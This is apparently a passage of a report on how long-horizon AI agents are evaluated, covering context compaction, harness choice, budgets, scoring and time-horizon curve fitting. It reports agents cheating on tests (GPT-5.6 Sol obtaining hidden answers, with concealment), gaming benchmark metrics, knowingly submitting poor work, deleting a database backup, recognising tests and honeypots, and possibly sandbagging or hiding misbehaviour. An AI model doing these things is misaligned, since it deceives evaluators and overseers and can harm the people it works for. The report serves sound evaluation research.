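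What an agent can recover after compaction helps reconcile the two studies. In the benchmarks Salle and colleagues used, the goal never changes and the work stays on disk, so an agent can find most of what it needs by rereading its files. But if a summary omits an instruction that existed only in the context, the agent can't recover it. The program-rebuilding task began with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

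This pattern doesn't fit a constant survival rate like the one in the example above. About 69% of the rules survived the first summary. At that rate, fewer than 3% would have survived ten, but about 36% did. One likely reason is that the models differ so much. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules per compaction and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.51, so an average across models is a poor guide to any one of them.

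Real coding sessions showed a similar bias. Salle and colleagues took 269 instructions that users had given in 44 sessions and checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. *You don't need long context* (2026) also reports from practice that compaction can remove user preferences given in earlier instructions. These findings don't show that compaction causes cheating, which began before the first compaction in the program-rebuilding runs. But an agent can lose the instructions that made it acceptable to leave it unsupervised, and a test that scores only the finished work won't reveal the loss.

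### Models trained for compaction

Developers now train models to work with compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (November 19, 2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. OpenAI claimed that the model could work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task and had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. The company ran all the evaluations in the announcement with compaction switched on.

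METR estimated the same model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI measured how long the model ran, while METR measured the length of tasks by how long they take people.

This kind of training also makes the choice of harness matter more. If a model has learned to rely on summaries and its own earlier reasoning, removing them means testing it under conditions it wasn't trained for.

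### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to learn by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

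| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Testing Astra at one reasoning effort setting cost about $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness and about $17,000 to $23,000 in the Provider Adapter harness. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Changing the effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about three points in the Provider Adapter harness.

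OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

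OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed a similar pattern. Neither result isolates the effect of compaction, because both higher-scoring harnesses also kept the reasoning. The games may also be an extreme case, because a player in the basic setup has no files to build up. Its progress exists only in the context, much like the evidence in Chen and colleagues' search tasks.

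A difference this large can distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the model's 99.9% score as reaching the ceiling of the test. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including one of TNW's own, then compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

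### Comparing whole harnesses

METR's published time horizons come mostly from its own two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain agent loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then executes the best-rated action. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay on METR's chart, argues that these measurements miss much of what changed in 2025, because many of that year's practical gains came from Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex.

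METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. METR recalculated the time horizons many times from random resamples of the results. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

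METR attributes this to the products being designed for interactive use, with a user who checks in often. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering to do more for a user who didn't exist. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. METR concedes that its versions of both products were somewhat rough, and that a model trained specifically for Codex might do better there. It doubts that such a model would more than double the measured horizon, but even a doubling would mean that the measurement was a substantial underestimate.

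Other comparisons differ on the size of the effect. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites one of the largest, from a coding benchmark on which changing the harness moved scores by 27.4 points and changing the model moved them by 29.4, with the prompt, budget and scorer held fixed. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three harnesses in which the same model's score varied by up to 28 points, and another study in which the ranking of models reversed between harnesses.

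By contrast, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates differed by at most eight points between harnesses, though some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on long AI research tasks. Changing the harness changed each model's best score out of three runs by at most 0.035 and left the ranking the same. It changed the average of the three runs by up to 0.055, so the harness mainly affected reliability.

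Part of the disagreement probably comes from which harnesses were compared. Including a bad one widens the gap between the best and worst, while several mature coding products may differ very little. Models also suit different harnesses. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. *The Horizon Gap* lists separating the model's contribution to long-task ability from the harness's as an open measurement problem. These results don't solve it, but they show that evaluators can't safely ignore the harness.

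### Token, money and clock limits

An evaluation cannot finish if the agent never stops, so evaluators set a budget. They usually limit tokens, money, clock time or the number of actions, and each limit favours different agents.

A token limit is easy to reproduce, but only if the evaluator says which tokens count. The model rereads its whole context at each turn. Suppose each turn in the earlier example adds 2,000 tokens. The run takes 1,000 turns, and the context averages about 85,000 tokens, so the model reads about 85 million tokens in total, while the run adds only 2 million new ones. A limit of 10 million tokens would be generous if it counted only new tokens, but would end the run very early if it counted every token the model reads. Given the 40-fold differences in token use between coding harnesses, a tight limit can also lower an agent's score just because its harness uses more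 tokens.

A money limit reflects what an attacker or employer could afford and lets evaluators compare the agent's cost with a person's. But prices change, so a run that exceeds the limit today may fit within it after a price cut. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness with the lower scores also cost more at every effort setting, so an equal money limit could have widened the gap in scores.

A wall-clock limit suits tasks where speed matters, but it also counts time the agent spends waiting. Salle and colleagues gave agents ten hours to replicate a paper, partly because scores in earlier 36-hour runs had mostly levelled off within the first few hours. The same limit might be too short for a task whose experiments take days.

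Evaluators have the most trouble with a score that is still rising when the budget runs out. METR checks for this by plotting the score at each level of token use, counting every unfinished run as a failure. In its harness comparison, Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly flattened, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, so METR concluded that the budget probably wasn't a large factor.

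The repeat mattered because the curve alone can mislead. METR told agents how many tokens they had left, and an agent that knows it has 8 million may pace itself differently from one that has 32 million. Cutting a long run off at 8 million tokens therefore doesn't show what the agent would have done if it had started with that budget. A flat curve can also mean that the agent gave up early. Salle and colleagues had to deal with this in the paper-replication runs, so when the model stopped acting, the harness sent a message telling it to take the next step and that it had plenty of time left.

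Suppose an agent completes 40% of tasks with 4 million tokens, 48% with 8 million and 55% with 16 million. A good report would give all three figures, say that the last doubling of the budget added seven percentage points, and describe 55% as a lower bound on what the agent could do with more tokens. Reporting only the 55% would suggest that a larger budget wouldn't help, which nobody has shown. Extending the trend to 32 million tokens would be a guess, so if the result affects a safety decision, the evaluator should run at least some of the tasks at that budget.

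### Weak harnesses and tuned harnesses

Evaluators disagree about how much effort to put into the harness. One concern is under-elicitation, or failing to get a model's best performance in a test. People can improve a harness after a model's release without retraining the model, so a low score in a weak harness may be a poor predictor of what users or attackers will achieve a few months later. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this concern particularly well because OpenAI already used the two missing settings in its own products.

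The opposite concern is that when a harness is built around one test, the score reflects its designers' work as well as the model's ability. Someone who has studied a set of games can supply tools and instructions that make those games easier but wouldn't help an agent with an unfamiliar company's network. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness minimal partly to make comparisons between developers fair, and it believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

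These concerns apply to different features of a harness. Keeping a model's reasoning and compacting its context help on almost any long task, so leaving them out seems hard to defend when the purpose is to find out what a model could do. A program that reads the board of a particular game is useful only for that game. If the model writes the program during the run, as Astra did in a third harness that let it execute code, the result is evidence of the model's ability with tools, but it is much weaker evidence if a developer supplies the program beforehand.

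It can be hard to tell from a score alone which kind of help a harness gave. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Strands Agents makes the harness and ran the test itself. If the harness contains nothing specific to the games, the official figure greatly understates what the model can do, but confirming this would require an independent run on games the developers haven't seen.

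Using two harnesses is probably best. One should be simple and fixed, to allow comparisons between models and over time. The other should be the best general-purpose harness the evaluator can build or obtain, tuned on separate tasks and then run unchanged on the test. ARC Prize now reports both of its conditions, with labels, for much the same reason. The score from the second harness matters more for safety decisions, where underestimating a model's abilities is the greater danger. METR's comparison suggests that a simple harness can sometimes match a commercial one, but an evaluator has to check this for each new model.

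Reading failed runs is also an easy way to find under-elicitation. OpenAI noticed the discarded reasoning by examining Sol's attempts at the games. METR looked at tasks where a product harness did much worse than METR's own harness and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

### What to report about the harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish a "Harness Card" with each result. For a long-running agent, a report should state at least:

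- the exact model and its reasoning effort, and the name and version of the harness;
- the tools available, including internet access, code execution and sub-agents;
- the size of the context window, what triggers compaction, what the harness keeps word for word, which model writes the summary, and how many compactions a typical run contained;
- whether earlier reasoning, notes and files remained available after a compaction;
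- the limits on tokens, money, clock time and actions, which tokens counted, and whether the agent knew its budget;
- what ended each run, and whether the harness urged the agent to continue when it stopped;
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average or the best of them;
- how much the evaluator tuned the harness, and on which tasks;
- the score at several budgets, with a note if it was still rising at the largest.

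Evaluators should also keep the full record of each run. Inspect does this by default because its compaction changes only what the model sees. If people can read the summaries, anyone who doubts a result can then compare them with the original history and look for the instruction or fact whose loss caused the failure.

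## Scoring long runs

At the end of a run, the evaluator has a finished product, such as a repaired program, and a record of everything the agent did to make it. A ten-minute task leaves little room for partial success, so most scoring methods agree. On a task that lasts days, an agent can complete most of the parts, ruin the result at the end, or find a way to get the score without doing the work. In those cases, different scoring methods give very different results for the same run.

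### Pass or fail

METR bases its time horizons on how often an agent succeeds at each task. It runs the agent six times per task, and a program usually checks whether each result passes. A pass means the agent completed the whole task.

Running an agent several times on each task is more informative than running it once. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Success at that length therefore depended heavily on the task, and retrying after a failure would often not have helped.

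What a pass rate hides is how close the agent came. Take a project with ten parts, all of which have to work, and an agent that gets each part right with the same independent probability:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of passing | Average share of parts right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |

An evaluator with six runs would almost certainly see only failures from both of the weaker agents, although one is clearly better. When an agent already succeeds on most parts of a task, a small improvement in each part nearly doubles the pass rate. Repeated failures on very long tasks are therefore poor evidence that a model is far from passing them, which is a problem for a developer that relies on those failures in a safety argument.

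### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A scoring program can also pass an agent that has not done the work. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within its intended limits. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide their scores.

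In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In some runs, for example, the agent had got hold of information about the expected answer that the task designers meant to hide. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
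|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Even after METR discarded the cheating runs, the data were compatible with anything from under two days to more than five years of human work.

An agent's success rate on a task can depend heavily on how cheating runs are scored. If an agent has two honest successes, one honest failure and three cheating runs, its success rate is 33% with cheating counted as failure, 67% with the cheating runs discarded and 83% with cheating counted as success. If it cheats in all six runs, the rate is 0% with cheating counted as failure and 100% with it counted as success, while discarding the runs leaves no result. When METR discarded cheating runs, it lost all its data on several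 informative long tasks, of which the suite had few.

Each way of scoring runs in which the agent cheated involves a guess about what it would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would never have succeeded, but the agent may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Discarding them assumes the honest runs are typical, which overstates the agent's ability if it cheats mainly when honest work isn't making progress. Counting them as successes is the hardest to defend, because the agent has not shown the ability the task was supposed to test. Finding a hole in a test environment takes skill that is relevant to cybersecurity, but it is not evidence that the agent can complete a long engineering project.

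METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The lowest, 11.3 hours, isn't a firm lower bound because any cheating the reviewers missed still counts as honest success. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them might change the same model's time horizon. The two larger estimates are far above 16 hours, the point at which METR stops trusting the suite.

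The uncertainty also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Few other comparisons of leading models depend so much on a scoring rule. The interval is 5 to 40 hours, so the order could easily be wrong even under METR's standard rule.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The conclusion seems reasonable, but the time horizon measurement contributed very little to it. METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public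 not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Rerunning the affected tasks with the bugs fixed and the rules stated more plainly would be better than choosing among the three guesses. That takes time, and a capable agent may find another way around the task. Until an evaluator reruns them, publishing all three figures, as METR did, at least shows readers how much the result depends on the choice.

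### Partial credit and continuous scores

Partial credit gives an agent points for each part of a task it gets right. In the ten-part project, it would separate the agent that gets 50% of the parts right from the one that gets 60%, which a pass rate can't do.

However, someone has to decide what each part is worth, and a useless or harmful result can still get a high score. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* gives the example of an agent that deleted a database's backup before it had finished moving the database, which left no way to recover. A scheme that gave equal points to every step could give this run a high score, even though the database's owner would have been better off without the agent. An evaluator can guard against this by specifying errors that reduce the whole score to zero. Long tasks also contain a lot of routine work, such as installing software and reading files, so an agent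 might earn 40% of the points without attempting anything difficult.

A continuous score suits work that has no natural finishing point, such as making a program faster. *Beyond Final Scores* tested seven models on 36 tasks of this kind, running each model three times on each task with a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Every task began with a working but deliberately poor program. A scoring program then rated the agent's final version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting program and an expert's solution.

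The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 when scores were averaged over three runs, but only 0.122 when each model's best run was used. The gap was smaller on best scores because weaker models could produce competitive solutions but did so less consistently. The best score matters more for an attacker who can test results in private, while the average matters more for an agent that gets only one attempt.

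Neither figure shows how long a person would need to do as well. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post about a machine-learning benchmark, addresses this by setting several pass marks on the same task, from 25% to 95%, each with its own human time. A researcher might reach the lowest mark in an hour and need a week for the highest, so one task can serve as several tasks of different lengths. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 38 hours, over three times the roughly 11 hours that Transformer's comparison suggests for the model on METR's suite. The gap could come from the difference in tasks or from the human times, which language models predicted because there was no money to time people.

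### The expenditure horizon

METR has also tried measuring improvement in dollars. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that budget. METR counts the cost of running the model, the computing power for experiments and human labour. The Decoder traces the idea to a pattern in METR's earlier tests, in which agents often solved cheap, simple problems faster than people but fell behind as budgets and difficulty grew.

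METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, where it had estimated that each one-percent gain in speed takes 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that costs about $2,500. The agents started from a highly optimised March 2026 version of the training program and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

A horizon of $0 means that the agent was not better value than human work at any budget. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. When METR checked their apparent gains carefully, it found only random noise. This is a common problem with continuous scores, because an agent that tries many small changes and keeps the best result will often keep a lucky one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, but both were well behind the human rate by the end of the budget, since $10,000 of human work would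 have bought about 4%. METR valued all the human effort in the project at about $250,000, so the highest expenditure horizon was a little over 1% of that.

The measure depends on prices as well as ability. An agent's expenditure horizon can't exceed what it would cost to get its whole gain from people. For a gain of 1.5%, that limit is $3,750 at the human rate METR used. If the human rate doubled, the limit would rise to $7,500, even though the agent would be no better. Cheaper computing would also raise the horizon. A developer that set a safety threshold in dollars would therefore also have to fix the prices used to calculate the horizon.

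The dollar figure also doesn't show what kind of improvement an agent makes. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but he called most of them parameter tweaking. He praised one clever low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5. The agents tried to cheat here as well, with shortcuts that improved the measured time but would have been useless in practice, so someone still had to read their work.

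METR's results cover agents working alone, and only models older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. METR has since tried a way to measure what AI adds to human researchers. *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its research notes, describes a pilot from November 30, 2026 in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model (giving it further training). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. This design can show what the newer model adds over the older one, but not how much either speeds up a researcher compared with working without AI.

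### Expert judgment

If no program can recognise good work, a person has to read it. A patch can pass every test and still duplicate existing code or confuse the next programmer who has to change it. This may partly explain why agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole. Expert judgment can also check automatic scores. METR compared its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its staff's impressions of the model and the results on manually scored tasks, and found they broadly matched.

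The November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues also tested the models' own judgment. One task had models design evaluations, and another had them score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. The same summary reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

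Newsroom America does not define the bar, but these results are compatible if it is lower than usefulness, for example if it marks a competent proposal. On that reading, the models improved over the year but still produced nothing METR wanted to use. Pass-or-fail scoring for usefulness would have given zero both times and missed the improvement.

The finding that no evaluation was useful would mean more with a comparison group. Researchers discard many of their own ideas, so an evaluator needs to know how often the same graders would accept a colleague's proposal. The graders ideally wouldn't know who or what wrote each one. Scoring philosophical arguments is also difficult because someone must first decide what the right scores are. If experts disagree about an argument, a model can lose marks for siding with the minority.

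Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One likely reason is the time that grading takes. If a reviewer needs a day to assess a week of output, six runs on each of 30 tasks would take 180 days of expert time for every model. Graders' standards may also change from one year to the next as they get used to better work. An evaluator can check for this by mixing some older work in with the new.

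### Scoring the process

An evaluator has to score the record of a run to find where it went wrong, because even a good judgment of the final product doesn't show that.

HORIZON, the test suite in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, makes tasks longer in controlled steps, either by inserting further necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. They sorted the failures into seven categories, and one run could belong to several:

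- failing to notice a change in the environment;
- misunderstanding the instructions;
- making false assumptions;
- planning badly;
- building on earlier mistakes;
- running into the limits of memory;
- forgetting a constraint.

As tasks got longer, agents failed mainly at planning and memory. Knowing how agents fail is more useful for prediction than knowing that their success rate fell. A better harness may fix some memory failures, so a developer shouldn't rely on those failures to keep a model safe. Planning failures may be harder to fix without changing the model, though the paper argues that both types call for better methods and not just larger models.

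The way the researchers lengthened the tasks may have influenced this result. Joining independent tasks gives an agent more to remember but doesn't necessarily make any part depend on another, and METR would not count the combination as one long task. The labels are also uncertain because a language model assigned most of them. On a trial set of 40 runs, the researchers measured agreement with kappa, (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* is the rate expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.61 between human annotators and 0.84 between humans and the model. The model's labels can hardly be more reliable than the human labels used to check them, and 40 runs provide few examples of some categories.

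*Beyond Final Scores* avoids such labels by calculating three process scores with fixed rules. Solution framing measures the agent's best score so far in the early, middle and late parts of the run, which rewards finding a good approach early. Execution measures how reliably the agent's changes produce a program that runs correctly, with a deduction for failed builds. Feedback control measures whether the agent keeps its best result and recovers after a change that makes things worse.

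| Model | Final score | Solution framing | Execution | Feedback control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same final score, but GPT-5.5 is better at producing working changes and worse at keeping its gains. Its difficulty keeping gains offers a safety evaluator little reassurance, because a harness could save the best version automatically. Saving versions would help much less with a model that never finds a good approach.

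The bottleneck also changes with the type of task, which a single average would hide. On tasks that involve programming graphics processors, agents averaged only 0.370 for solution framing but 0.924 for feedback control. When developing models, they nearly always produced something that ran (0.985 for execution) but had their lowest feedback control score, 0.743.

Process scores also have limitations. Solution framing uses the same scoring program as the final score, so it misses promising ideas that haven't yet improved the results. An agent that makes few risky changes can score high on feedback control because it has little to recover from. LongCat-2.0 had the highest feedback control of the seven models, 0.928, but came sixth on final score. The researchers also told every agent to keep a journal and save its work after each iteration, which may have helped the agents as well as the scorers.

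None of the three scores measures originality, so the researchers had language models look for new approaches in the best solution from each model on each task. Only three of the 252 solutions qualified. For anyone worried that agents will take over AI research, this result may matter more than the final scores, because an agent can get close to an expert's solution by combining known techniques. But some research advances that way too, and the tasks rewarded improvement whether or not it was original.

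### Models that recognise a test

All of these scores depend on the assumption that an agent behaves much the same in a test as it would elsewhere. That assumption is less certain if the agent can tell it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

METR's *Notes* summarise a November 16, 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor. They had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and 36 capability tests, which check what it can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot, a deliberate temptation to misbehave.

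Awareness of being tested can raise or lower an agent's score. An agent that works out how it is scored can aim for the score instead of the goal. Its result is too high if reviewers miss this, and may be too low if they catch it and count the run as a failure. A model could also fail on purpose, called sandbagging, if it had learned that a high score leads to restrictions. METR reported cheating and concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol, but not sandbagging. Still, a model that could tell alignment tests from capability tests would find it easier to behave well in alignment tests and change its effort only in capability tests.

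This problem probably affects long tasks more than short ones. An agent that works for days in a simulated company has many chances to notice that its colleagues never write first or that all the files date from the same afternoon. Keeping the simulation convincing for that long adds to the cost of an already expensive task.

Evaluators can look for the effect by removing the clues from some copies of a task and comparing the scores. They can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and says it does not penalise the model in training for what it writes there, because that might teach the model to hide its intentions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because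 that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

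## Turning scores into a time horizon

After scoring, an evaluator has a human completion time and the agent's success rate for each task. METR fits a curve to a few hundred of these pairs to estimate the agent's chance of success at every task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a suite has many tasks shorter and longer than that, most sensible curves give similar time horizons. The strongest models of 2026 fail too few of METR's tasks for this to hold, so their time horizons depend heavily on the shape of the curve and on a handful of long tasks.

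### The logistic curve

METR assumes that an agent's odds of success fall by the same factor every time the human time doubles. Going from one hour to two therefore costs the agent as much as going from ten hours to twenty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)

- *p* is the predicted chance that the agent completes the task.
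- *t* is the task's human time.
- *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- *x* is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), in units called logits. It is 0 at 50% success and about 1.39 at 80%.

When *t* equals *h*, *x* is 0 and the agent has a 50% chance of success. Each doubling of *t* lowers *x* by *β* × ln 2, or about 0.69*β*.

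For each AI model separately, METR looks for the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task gets a weight of one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. The horizon at any other success rate *p* then follows from the same two numbers:

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

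For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's first estimates of GPT-5's time horizon, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is about 5.5 times as long, or 2.45 doublings. Between the two horizons, *x* falls from 1.39 to 0, which is 0.57 logits per doubling, so *β* is about 0.82. The formula then gives horizons of under four minutes at 95% success and about half a minute at 99%.

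METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and METR expects the result to be much more sensitive to its methods and to broken tasks. If one short task in a hundred had a faulty scorer, a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the choice of curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and so can't fit the short tasks and the long tasks separately. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) points out that an agent can lower its 80% horizon by getting better at hard tasks where it succeeds about 20% of the time, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. METR thinks a more flexible curve would be better, but it used this one because it had treated the 80% figure as a robustness check and wanted a method that people could easily understand.

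### A constant rate of failure

A logistic curve is a convenient shape and doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical problems, makes this point and tests an alternative that comes closer to an explanation. Toby Ord proposed the idea for AI agents in 2025. Suppose every minute of a task, in human time, carries the same small chance of an error that ruins the work. Success then decays exponentially with task length, and *h* is a half-life:

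*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Under this rule the 80% horizon is always log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Both curves can pass through GPT-5's 50% horizon, but they differ everywhere else:

| Success rate | Logistic curve fitted to GPT-5 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min |
| 95% | 3.7 min | 10 min |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 min |

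GPT-5's reported 80% horizon is little more than half what a constant failure rate predicts. Taken at face value, this means the risk per minute is higher on short tasks than on long ones. Perhaps most fatal errors happen early, when the agent interprets the task, or perhaps longer tasks give the agent more chances to catch its mistakes.

The gap doesn't prove either of these, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. If half the tasks had a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half had one of ten hours, each task would follow the constant-rate rule exactly. But across all of them, the agent's success rate would fall to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. GPT-5's results look like such a mixture, since it always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. *On the estimation and validity of AI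 time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found this all-or-nothing pattern across 26 AI models. When models attempted a task repeatedly, 83% of the sets of runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because some tasks that look short are really long. METR estimated the effect for Claude Opus 4.6 by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The adjustment raised the ratio of the model's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon from about a tenth to about a sixth. That is still well below 0.32, and METR warns that the adjustment is very uncertain.

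So far the data don't show which curve is right. On the mathematical problems, both curves produced similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. METR also tried a survival curve, which allows the failure rate to change with task length, and it predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve. Extrapolations to 95% or 99% depend on the choice of curve, which changes the 99% horizon in the table fourfold.

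### Error bars near the end of the suite

To get a confidence interval, METR draws task families at random from its suite, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It fits the curve to this resampled data and repeats the process many times. The interval shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had collected a different set of similar tasks.

The first five rows below come from METR's published January 2026 revision of the suite. The last row combines METR's March estimate with the interval Lee reports.

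| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h | 5.5 |

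The upper end can be very high because only failures limit a horizon from above. Suppose a suite consists of five 20-hour tasks and an agent passes four. With GPT-5's slope, the chance of exactly this result is 30% for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, 40% for a 160-hour horizon and 22% for a 640-hour horizon, so the result hardly distinguishes between them. An agent with a five-hour horizon would pass at least four only about 1% of the time, so the same tasks give a fairly firm lower limit.

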